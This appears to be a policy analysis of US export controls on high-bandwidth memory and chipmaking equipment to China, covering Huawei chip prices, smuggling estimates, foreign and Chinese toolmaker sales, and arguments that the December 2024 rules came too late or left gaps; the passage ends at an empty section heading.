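In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Reuters reported that Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and that the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised prices by similar amounts. HBM on China's grey market typically cost several times what buyers elsewhere paid.

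If the $4,000 a Shenzhen broker quoted in November is the price of one HBM3E stack, the four stacks in Huawei's 950DT would cost $16,000, or about 43% of the card's quoted price. Epoch AI had assumed the 950DT would cost $20,000, which would give it about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At Huawei's quoted price, it offers roughly half as much.

The gap between Chinese and foreign prices is better evidence of the control's effect than the Chinese price alone, because a worldwide shortage raises prices everywhere, while an export control raises them mainly in China. Part of the gap reflects smugglers' risks and the stacks ruined during removal from decoy packages, but smugglers bear those costs only because the trade is illegal.

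Prices of finished AI chips are less informative. The price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, an increase of at least a third. The 910C, which uses HBM, rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000, or 22%. If the 950PR contains no HBM, the HBM control cannot have raised its memory costs directly. Its price increase could be due to more expensive ordinary memory or to demand from customers who could not get chips with HBM.

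The broker's price also casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI took unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday (which has denied breaking export rules), and converted it into memory at $15 per gigabyte. At that rate a 24-gigabyte stack costs $360, which fits the "several hundred dollars" the broker recalled from a year earlier. At the later price of $4,000, the same stack costs $167 per gigabyte. If the distributors charged anything near that, their revenue would represent far less memory than Epoch AI estimated. But the estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out smugglers who publish no accounts.

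### Rival explanations of the shortage

Chinese buyers would have had trouble getting enough HBM in 2026 even without the control. Reuters (2025) reported that SK Hynix had sold all its chips for 2026 by October 2025 and that Samsung had found customers for its HBM. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had told Micron they would take as much memory as it could deliver, at any price. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to South Korea to plead for supplies. According to Epoch AI, even Nvidia is reducing the memory in its next flagship chip.

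In 2024, Samsung had HBM2E that Western companies did not want. A worldwide shortage has since made HBM expensive, so the control has probably kept less memory out of China in 2026 than it would have in a year of surplus. But some Chinese companies already pay several times the foreign price, so without the control they could have outbid other customers for at least part of the supply. The control therefore helps to explain why so little HBM goes to China.

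Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei is short of memory but not of processors. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies from TSMC in violation of US controls, and they expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025 to replace that source. A small share of SMIC's advanced production would then be enough for more than a million dies.

Epoch AI also treats memory as the main limit, but notes that its figures would be upper bounds if processors or advanced packaging ran short first. There are signs that SMIC is struggling to make large processor dies. Huawei reduced its dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950, probably because so many of the larger ones would have been defective.

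Huawei's product range is the best evidence that memory is a tighter limit than processors. The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor die, but Huawei quotes about three times as much for the 950DT, which has HBM. If Huawei had enough HBM and too few processors, it would have a strong incentive to put most of those processors into the 950DT. Instead, it reportedly planned 750,000 of the cheaper 950PR for 2026. Some customers may prefer the 950PR for certain work, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

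Other Chinese designers appear to have similar problems. Sources told Reuters in October that AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output. Popa (2026) reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as its chip supply tightened. However, Iluvatar CoreX reportedly doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, to 100,000 units, partly by giving up processors it had meant to use itself.

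The control has therefore affected the quality of Huawei's chips more clearly than their number. Patel and colleagues predicted that without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models and for serving them at scale, and did not expect it to support hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips will have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship in 2026.

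### Proposals to relax the control

During trade talks in 2025, China asked US officials to relax the HBM control but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues. They conclude that Beijing also saw memory as the bottleneck. The request fits that conclusion, although negotiators may ask for what they think they can get as well as what they need most.

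The United States did not grant the request in the Busan truce, and the HBM entry was still in force after the two governments extended the truce in 2026.

SemiAnalysis calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026, compared with about 300,000 using Chinese memory alone. The higher figure is an extreme case because it assumes that all of China's most advanced processor capacity would go into Ascend chips and doesn't account for the worldwide HBM shortage.

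Epoch AI modeled a similar case for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much usable HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100 equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. The result would be much the same if the imports were legal. The imported memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, a price that Epoch AI calls very conservative.

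Supporters of relaxing the control could point out that Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia and that memory makers would gain a large market. Opponents could answer that an elevenfold increase in Huawei's output would matter a great deal to China, however much Nvidia produced. The control should also become less useful in negotiations if CXMT expands as planned. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

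## Chinese toolmakers and tool imports since the rules

Chinese factories need chipmaking machines to produce their own HBM and AI processors, and they bought many foreign ones before the December 2024 package. China imported $47.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, including $14.3 billion from Japan, according to customs figures in TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales data from the five largest foreign toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), whose combined revenue from China reached $38 billion in fiscal 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

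Part of this growth was stockpiling, as Gregory Allen described in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (November 2024). That July, the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, had told investors to expect fewer Chinese orders because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought. Allen concluded that many machines had not yet been installed.

Chinese buyers hurried to get ASML's 1980i immersion scanner. According to the House committee, their orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while export restrictions cut their orders for the better 2050i and 2100i to zero. China bought 70% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024, up from 26% in 2022.

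### Imports and foreign sales after the package

China continued to import large amounts of foreign chipmaking equipment in 2025. It bought $7.1 billion worth in September, 42% more than a year earlier, according to the *China Semicap Imports Tracker* (2025). But monthly figures are erratic, and September's total was 68% above August's.

Where the tools shipped from changed more than total imports did. The 2025 figures below come from Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift*, and the 2024 figures are calculated from its growth rates. Nikkei's customs series appears narrower than TrendForce's, so the two should not be added together.

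| Shipped from | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | About $4.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Malaysia | Less than $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| United States | About $3.0 billion | About $2.0 billion |

Direct imports from the United States fell to their lowest since 2017, but the three countries together shipped more to China than in 2024. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, which make many of their tools in Singapore and Malaysia, earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025. That is more than nine times the value of direct US shipments, although the companies' revenue also includes services. They began moving production abroad well before the December 2024 controls. Allen calculated that their equipment sales to China were 1.6 times the value of US exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024.

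| Company | China's share of revenue, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 36% | 29% | About 20% expected |
| Tokyo Electron | 44% | More than 40% | 27% in January to March |
| Applied Materials | 36% | More than 30% | – |
| Lam Research | About 42% | More than 30% | – |
| KLA | – | More than 30% | – |

Most of the 2024 shares come from the House committee, as reported in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Lam's share is calculated from other figures in the committee's report. The companies' fiscal years differ, so the columns only roughly match calendar years. ASML's forecast for 2026 comes from Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026).

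Japanese companies' sales to China also fell in absolute terms. A falling share alone can mean that sales elsewhere grew faster, as they did during the AI boom. 华侨网's *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Nikkei report, puts the combined China sales of five Japanese toolmakers at 1.47 trillion yen in the year to March 2026. That was 12% less than a year before (10% in the headline) and the first fall on record. Sales by the three that make wafer-processing equipment fell by almost 20%.

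China's total spending on equipment held steady at $49.3 billion in 2025, so Chinese toolmakers probably took some of the business that the Japanese companies lost. The stockpiling in 2024 could also explain some of the decline, since a factory with uninstalled machines has less reason to order more.

### Sales to restricted factories

The House committee also examined who bought the tools. It counted a customer as restricted if the company or a known affiliate was on the Entity List, the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, or a Treasury list that bars certain investments. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were restricted at the time of sale, 56% less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Together, the two foreign companies' sales to restricted companies were more than triple their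 2022 level and over five times those of the American toolmakers.

The committee did not look for or allege illegal sales. Two of its three lists do not require export licences, and the Dutch and Japanese companies mostly did not need American licences. BIS had also approved many sales. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22, and left the rest pending or returned them without a decision. These applications fell under the lenient policy that BIS tightened in December 2024.

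Lam's figures suggest that sales sometimes shifted to new customers before the US restricted them. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's revenue from companies already restricted at the time of sale fell by about $900 million, but its revenue from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspected that new companies had taken over the work of listed ones. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En were each among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, so they already had the machines when BIS added them to the Entity List in the package.

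In the first months of 2025, sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to restricted companies were slightly below their 2024 level. The committee could not tell whether the drop would last or only reflected delivery dates.

### How the listed toolmakers fared

Naura kept growing after BIS listed it, but its profits no longer grew as fast as its sales. The annual figures below come from Naura's annual report for 2024, *2024年年度报告* (2025), and its summary of its 2025 results (Naura, 2026). The 2026 figures come from *半导体设备企业三季报* (张, 2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

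| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth | Net profit (billion yuan) | Growth | Profit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29.8 | 35% | 5.6 | 44% | 19% |
| 2025 | 39.4 | 31% | 5.5 | −2% | 14% |
| January to September 2026 | 31.5 | 15% | 5.4 | About 5% | 17% |

Nikkei Asia wrote that China's top toolmakers all reported record profits for 2025, but Naura's own accounts show that its profit fell slightly. Its revenue rose 25% in the first half of 2026 (Li, 2026, *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*) but only 1% in the third quarter.

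Piotech's net profit more than quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026, but the increase is a poor measure of its machine sales, because gains on its financial investments were about 1.6 billion yuan higher than a year earlier. Its third-quarter revenue rose by only 2%. ACM Research (Shanghai)'s profit fell by 15% to 1.07 billion yuan, which it attributed mainly to smaller investment gains, while its unfilled orders rose by 88% to 17.1 billion yuan. Orders are a better guide to demand than profit, although a machine can take months to deliver and the customer can take up to two more years to test and accept it.

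Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that nine of ten publicly traded Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by 14% to 49%, but that most did not improve their gross margins. An analyst at the investment bank Needham told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers may be undercutting one another on price.

SiCarrier, a toolmaker that works closely with Huawei, publishes no comparable accounts. It first showed its machines publicly in March 2025, including etching, deposition and measuring tools, at the Semicon China trade fair in Shanghai. That October, affiliated companies presented circuit design software and a high-speed oscilloscope at a fair in Shenzhen. According to the House committee, SiCarrier raised $2.8 billion for a quarter of one subsidiary, valuing it at about $11 billion. Another subsidiary,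 Yuliangsheng, had reportedly built a prototype deep-ultraviolet scanner that SMIC was testing. A trade fair display or a prototype does not prove that a machine can run reliably in a factory, and investors may have been paying for SiCarrier's political backing as much as for its products.

### The dependence on foreign parts

In October 2026 Naura warned that a shortage of certain materials was putting pressure on some deliveries. It did not blame US rules or say that the materials were foreign. Naura said its gross margin fell from 41.4% to 39.4% because new products were still in testing with customers, upgrading components cost more, and large buyers received discounts. Of these reasons, only the cost of upgrading components is obviously connected to the listing, and Naura did not mention a connection.

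BIS left Naura's rival AMEC off the Entity List in the package, and AMEC's gross margin rose by 2.6 percentage points in the first half of 2026, to 39.7%. That fits the idea that the listing raised Naura's costs, but the comparison is rough because the two companies sell different ranges of machines and may have offered different discounts.

Chinese toolmakers can still buy many parts from outside the United States. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told Congress that allied governments do not restrict sales of components to Chinese toolmakers, except those specially designed for the tools they control country-wide (McGuire 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*). Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that European and Japanese suppliers can replace many American parts. If so, the listing may have reduced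 American suppliers' sales more than Naura's production.

Some parts, such as the optics cited by the House committee, have no easy substitute anywhere. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single supplier, Zeiss, and says it could not continue in business without them. Chinese lithography companies have no source of comparable quality. Chinese chipmakers also have trouble replacing parts in the foreign machines they already own, and one industry executive told Nikkei Asia that they were taking consumable parts from some machines to repair others.

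### How much China now buys at home

Estimates of the Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2025 range from 21% to 35%, mainly because they measure different things.

| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Earlier share | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIR, a Japanese research firm | Value of wafer-processing tools | 10% in 2021 | 21% |
| Soochow Securities | All tools | 20% in 2024 | 22% (forecast) |
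| Ijiwei, a Chinese research firm | Value of new purchases | – | 23% |
| DIGITIMES | Tools installed | About 25% in 2024 | About 35% |

The MIR figures are from 华侨网. The Soochow forecast is by two of the brokerage's analysts, 周 and 李 (2026). Ijiwei's figures are from an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), which also gives the Chinese-made share of installed tools as 35%. The DIGITIMES figures are from *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026).

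If Chinese companies supplied 35% of the tools but received 23% of the money, their average machine cost a little over half as much as a foreign one. That would be partly because they sell almost no lithography scanners, which are the most expensive machines. In the year after the package, the share of installed tools rose by ten points, but on Soochow's figures the overall share rose by only about two.

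Progress varies widely by type of tool. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET measured Chinese companies' share of the world market in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026). China accounts for about 37% of world purchases. If Chinese toolmakers sold only at home, and China bought 37% of every type, their shares of the Chinese market would be roughly as follows:

| Type of tool | Share of world market, 2025 | Implied share of Chinese market |
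|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | 34% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | 28% |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 26% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | 0.5% |

These are rough conversions. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives a higher figure of 40% for etching and deposition.

Foreign companies still dominate lithography, high-end measurement and ion implantation, according to Yole Group, a French market research firm. That may be changing in ion implantation, where Dohmen and Feldgoise found that Chinese companies gained 2.8 percentage points of the world market in 2025, their largest gain in any type of tool, after losing share over the previous five years. Soochow's analysts put the domestic share below 25% in lithography, inspection, cleaning and the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material.

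The average share of tools bought from Chinese suppliers overstates China's independence because a production line needs every type of tool. A factory that could buy 95% of its machines in China would still make no chips without the rest. McGuire estimated in November 2025 that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90-nanometre, a technology that reached the market in 2004.

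### Output of advanced logic chips

The tool controls mainly target advanced chips. The House committee, which wanted much stricter rules, found in October 2025 that China's capacity for advanced logic had grown only slightly since BIS listed SMIC in 2020 and imposed country-wide controls in 2022. It credited the controls with part of this slow growth. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips with older immersion scanners, but the committee judged that it did so with much lower efficiency and yield.

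Huawei's AI chip sales are a poor measure of SMIC's progress. US officials estimated that China would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Epoch AI put Huawei's output at 800,000. Huawei's 2.9 million dies from TSMC could explain much of the gap. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that supply is enough for more than 1.4 million chips before losses, without any SMIC dies.

Nikkei Asia reported in 2026 that SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei planned to rapidly expand production of 7-nanometre and even 5-nanometre chips. They can use scanners bought before the Dutch restrictions and rely on foreign engineers to maintain them. McGuire testified that allied companies still had staff at advanced Chinese factories, including those of SMIC and Huawei, and that China probably could not keep its immersion scanners running without ASML's help. Any increase in output in 2026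 would therefore result partly from purchases made before December 2024.

### What else could explain the changes

The Chinese state was funding toolmakers long before the December 2024 controls. The House committee estimates that China's main semiconductor fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds since 2014. Allen reports that Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the first broad US controls. State companies and funds own nearly half of Naura, according to its shareholder list.

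In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, with some leeway for advanced production lines. Such a requirement would raise Chinese suppliers' share of sales even if foreign tools were freely available.

A worldwide shortage of tools is another cause. An August 2026 ETNews article, *[테크 차이나] “신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회* (김, 2026), reports that investment in AI data centres had lengthened delivery times for new machines and made even used ones scarce. A Chinese factory may buy an etching machine from Naura simply because a Japanese one would take too long to arrive.

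The package's effect is clearest for the companies BIS listed, whose American suppliers now needed licences. Its effect on the national totals is much harder to isolate, because the October 2022 controls, the Dutch and Japanese rules, and the expectation of further restrictions were all moving those totals in the same direction.

### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Many critics argue that restricting tools helps China's toolmakers by giving them customers. CSIS researchers Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell make this case in *China's Localization Drive*. They write that Beijing had subsidised toolmakers for years, but Chinese factories preferred foreign machines, which performed better. Once those factories feared losing their foreign suppliers, they had a commercial reason to test Chinese machines, report the faults and help improve them. Roger Dassen, finance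 chief of ASML, which would lose sales under the MATCH Act, made a similar prediction about the bill in October 2026.

Allen replies that China was committed to replacing foreign tools anyway. A 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese companies to supply 30% of the equipment for 20-to-14-nanometre production, and for China to make its own immersion scanners, by 2025. He also found that research spending by eight leading Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Chinese companies came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without US controls to spur them on.

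Allen accepts that controls made Chinese companies keener to buy from domestic suppliers. He cites the memory maker YMTC, which assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant US control applied to it. But he distinguishes wanting better domestic tools from being able to build them, which controls on parts and expertise make harder. The YMTC case supports both sides, since the company was not yet restricted but acted because it had seen Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE the year before.

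One way to test the two arguments is to compare wafer-processing equipment, which the controls cover, with testing and packaging equipment, which they mostly leave alone. If controls speed up replacement, Chinese companies should gain faster in wafer processing. Dohmen and Feldgoise found that in 2025 Chinese companies gained world market share in wafer-processing equipment but lost it in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging equipment. Sales to China by Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip testers, rose by about 20% in the year to March 2026.

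Over the longer period from 2021 to 2025, however, the domestic share of testing and packaging equipment rose from 19% to 36%, according to MIR, a larger gain in percentage points than in wafer processing. Chinese toolmakers have made the least progress in lithography, where the controls are among the tightest. Progress seems to depend more on how hard a tool is to make than on whether China is allowed to import it.

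After the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, according to Shivakumar and his colleagues. This suggests that loosening controls now would not restore China's old level of dependence, though Beijing might not have been so determined to reduce it without the earlier restrictions. Chinese chipmakers seem more open to foreign products. A Taiwanese executive told Nikkei Asia that they will keep buying foreign tools for as long as they can.

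Data on individual factories would be better evidence. If factories that can still import freely are switching to Chinese tools as fast as restricted ones, state orders and subsidies are probably the main cause. If restricted factories are switching much faster, the controls account for more of the shift. The House committee obtained this kind of customer data from the five foreign toolmakers, and the same breakdown of Naura's and AMEC's sales would make it much easier to tell which cause matters more.

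## Whether the rules came too late and were too weak

In 2026 Huawei was still building AI chips with Korean memory left over from 2024, and Chinese factories were still running foreign machines bought before the December 2024 package. Critics say Chinese companies could build up these stocks because the package came too late, and could keep buying afterward because BIS left out some companies and equipment. American chip companies complained instead that the rules were too complicated and would hurt them more than China.

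### The argument about delay

Gregory Allen of CSIS argued in December 2024 that the delay would significantly reduce the package's effect. Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula made a similar case in AI Frontiers in 2026. The argument has four steps:

1. The US government had reason to act much earlier. It had restricted AI processors since 2022 but let Chinese designers go on importing memory for processors of their own.
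2. Its plans became public months before it issued the rules.
3. Chinese companies used those months to stock up.
4. Their stocks were large enough to carry them through much of the period when the controls would have hurt most.

The dates support the second and third steps. The dates below come mainly from CSIS, Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, RTÉ's *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China* and Fortune (2024).

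| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers reportedly began stockpiling HBM |
| February | CXMT reportedly began buying equipment to make HBM, soon after American commentators had named HBM as a logical next target |
| Late July | Reuters reported that new US controls would probably cover HBM |
| 31 July | News reports described a draft rule on foreign-made tools, which officials planned to publish in August |
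| Early August | Reports said that huge Chinese purchases of HBM were under way |
| September | The Commerce Department announced separate controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking tools, with exemptions for countries that adopted similar measures |
| 27 November | Bloomberg described a nearly final draft of the package |
| 2 December | BIS issued the package |
| 31 December | Sellers had to comply with the memory and tool controls |

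The July draft already contained the package's most far-reaching idea, that one chip could bring a foreign machine under US law. The draft would also have put about 120 Chinese entities on the Entity List, including half a dozen chip factories. Anyone who read about the draft on 31 July had 124 days before BIS issued the rules and 153 days before sellers had to comply with the tool controls.

Hawkins (2024) reported in *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* that officials had considered listing six suppliers to Huawei, but by November planned to list only some of them and to leave out CXMT. Tokyo Electron's shares rose by as much as 10% on the news and Kokusai Electric's by 23%, so investors had evidently expected harsher controls.

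The fourth step is stronger for machines than for memory. Each stack of HBM is used up when it goes into an AI chip, and Rhodium Group predicted in December 2024 that stockpiling would help only for a short time. A machine can make chips for many years. Allen estimated, in a conversation published in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), that Chinese companies had bought three to five years' worth of equipment. AI Frontiers cites an analysis concluding that CXMT probably has enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

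But much of this buying came before the leaks. Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography machines imported to China rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024. The average price of comparable ASML machines worldwide rose by about 20%, so Chinese factories must have been choosing far more advanced models. Across several kinds of tool, average import prices peaked in late 2023 and levelled off in 2024. Officials had planned to issue a tool rule in August 2024, but even that would have come too late to stop most of this buying, so the damaging delay for tools was the two years after October 2022.

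### What an earlier rule could have achieved

BIS did not legally need to wait for allies before it controlled HBM. The foreign direct product rule that covers Korean memory dated from October 2022, and South Korea received no exemption when BIS acted. BIS could also have made the control binding immediately. China stockpiled an estimated 13 million HBM stacks, and Samsung shipped 7 million of them during the four weeks BIS gave companies to comply. An immediate control could have kept out more than half of the stockpile.

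In the same conversation, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said one reason for the grace period was that an immediate ban would have left suppliers with HBM2E inventory they could hardly sell, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted it. AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion. That would have been a painful loss for Samsung, but the grace period gave Huawei memory for hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

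Tools are a harder case because Chinese factories could buy many of them from Japan or the Netherlands. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that a network of factories tied to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024. If that spending were spread evenly over the year, about $3 billion of it would fall between August and December. If BIS had cut off the whole network in August but restricted only American companies, foreign rivals could have taken some of those companies' sales. Patel and colleagues call this a "lose-lose" outcome because the American company loses the order and the Chinese factory still gets a machine.

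Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, argued that the United States could have applied its law to Japanese and Dutch companies without their governments' consent, using only the foreign direct product rule and the threat of fines in the billions. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues had examined a version of this idea in which any American content would bring a tool under US law. They expected it to immediately stop China from adding capacity, and to leave existing factories badly handicapped or idle within six months.

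Patel and colleagues also expected the idea to offend allies, provoke severe Chinese retaliation, and make foreign toolmakers try even harder to design out American parts, although they thought the toolmakers could not succeed for years. They favoured it anyway because they believed AI might transform society over the next decade. A reader who expects less from AI could accept all their estimates and still prefer to wait for allies.

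### The argument about gaps

Critics of the rules' coverage argue that BIS cannot control what happens to a machine once it is in China, so an unrestricted factory can pass its machines or services to a restricted one. BIS nevertheless continued to restrict most equipment by factory and by use, and left several large buyers with access to it. The critics conclude that these buyers could supply the rest of the industry and defeat the purpose of the rules. Patel and colleagues therefore wanted BIS to treat all chip factories in China as interchangeable.

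John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, made many of the same criticisms in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. He wrote that the gaps had no national security justification and suggested that industry had too much influence over BIS (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules*, 2024).

The package did close one gap that Patel and colleagues had described five weeks earlier. The American toolmaker Lam could not export a certain etching chamber from the United States to an advanced Chinese factory, but it could legally ship the same chamber from its plant in Malaysia, even to a company on the Entity List, if no US persons took part. The new tool rule covers such shipments because Malaysia has no exemption.

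Other gaps remained, and BIS has since closed only some of them.

| Gap in December 2024 | Main change since | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT not on the Entity List | Stricter DRAM limits in January 2025 | Unlisted, but its advanced factories face controls |
| Unlisted factories linked to Huawei | One tool rule extended to unlisted makers of advanced logic and DRAM; 50% ownership rule in force for six weeks | Partly closed |
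| Softer policies for some listed chipmakers | None apparent | Open |
| Factories joined by a bridge or tunnel | None apparent | Mostly closed by the package itself, but BIS can grant clearance |
| License exception for Wuhan Xinxin | None apparent | Open |
| Foreign parts for Chinese toolmakers | None apparent from the main allies | Open |
| Tools for bonding memory layers directly together | None apparent | Open |

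**CXMT** was the largest omission. Patel called it Applied Materials' biggest Chinese customer, and Patel and colleagues say Applied had earned more than $3 billion from it. CSIS cites an unconfirmed DIGITIMES report that Japan's government argued forcefully against listing CXMT. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron.

The January 2025 limits at least made the name of CXMT's manufacturing process less important, because BIS now measures the memory cells themselves. According to Patel and colleagues, a new way of calculating half-pitch in 2023 had taken CXMT's memory out of the controls without any change to the process, which the company then renamed 19-nanometre. AI Frontiers cites reports from May 2025 that BIS was considering listing CXMT. According to AI Frontiers, officials appear to have shelved the idea for diplomatic reasons.

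A US official, asked how many of Huawei's factories were not on the list, told the Financial Times only that the controls focused on advanced production. Another person said that some plants were not yet operating, so nobody could be sure what they would make. Patel replied that a chipmaker buys most of its machines before it produces anything, so a government that waits for the first advanced chips will act too late. BIS seems to have accepted this reasoning for Wuhan Xinxin, which it listed because of what the company might do. The extended tool rule does not solve the problem, because it applies to unlisted factories only once they make advanced chips.

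Moolenaar objected that SMIC's plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen had three different licensing policies, and that SwaySure and Pengxinxu could still receive some American items. SMIC's allowance for 200-millimetre production looks minor, because machines built for that wafer size generally cannot handle the larger wafers used for advanced chips. The allowances for SwaySure and Pengxinxu matter more, because BIS linked both companies to Huawei's advanced production. However, BIS reviews licence applications under these allowances case by case and can still refuse them.

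Moolenaar described the package's treatment of connected buildings as a new loophole, while Rhodium Group described it as closing one. The rule's text favours Rhodium Group's reading, because a seller must treat connected buildings as one advanced factory unless BIS issues an advisory opinion to the contrary. But CSIS points out that BIS usually decides these opinions without other departments and keeps them private, and industry sources told Allen that such opinions had greatly expanded legal sales of tools to China. Because the opinions are usually private, outsiders cannot tell how well BIS has closed the gap.

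Allen considered the license exception for Wuhan Xinxin dangerous because the company was publicly planning a large expansion in HBM. It could buy equipment for ordinary chips and convert the factory later. He also expected chip companies to ask for the same exception for every factory that BIS listed in future. He conceded that Wuhan Xinxin had faced fewer restrictions before December 2024 because it was not yet on the Entity List. The exception also excludes the newer classes of tool, which limits what a converted factory could make.

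Patel said that American suppliers such as MKS Instruments could still sell subsystems to Chinese toolmakers that BIS had not listed. That is only partly true, since BIS already required a licence for controlled items going into many types of tool. The larger gap is in parts from allied countries. Patel and colleagues noted in October 2024 that US controls covered EUV scanners but not the Zeiss optics inside them, and proposed restricting fewer than 100 critical components. According to AI Frontiers, the package also omitted equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins memory layers into thinner stacks and will probably be needed for future HBM.

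### The case for calibrated controls

Officials defended the package's limits as deliberate. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler said the goal was to stop China from producing the most advanced technologies itself, while avoiding undue interference with other trade. BIS called this a "small yard, high fence" strategy, meaning strict control over a narrow set of technologies. A broader ban would be simpler but would also disrupt the supply of ordinary chips, which BIS did not consider a threat.

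The officials' other main reason was that China could buy from other countries. Five days after the package, Raimondo said she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea". In July an unnamed US official had told reporters that effective controls depend on many countries' support, according to RTÉ. On this view, controls need months of negotiation to work.

Allen accepts some of this reasoning. He points out that Dutch and Japanese licensing offices have fewer staff than BIS, so a public list of 140 names helps them judge license applications. A list also helps American reviewers when a Chinese company's lawyer assures them that the company makes only ordinary chips.

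Rhodium Group thought the package was stronger than early news reports suggested, because its parts reinforce one another. For example, a foreign supplier might avoid a newly listed Chinese toolmaker for fear that BIS would later add Footnote 5 to the toolmaker's entry. BIS had also given the next administration a way to pressure allies, since it could withdraw their exemptions if their own controls fell short. BIS does not appear to have withdrawn any exemptions in the following two years, which is why supporters of the MATCH Act want Congress to require action.

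There is also evidence that imperfect controls can work. CSIS reports that SMIC had expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but was still making only tens of thousands in late 2024. Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Both examples predate the package, so they support the general approach but not the particular choices BIS made in December.

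### The complaint that the rules went too far

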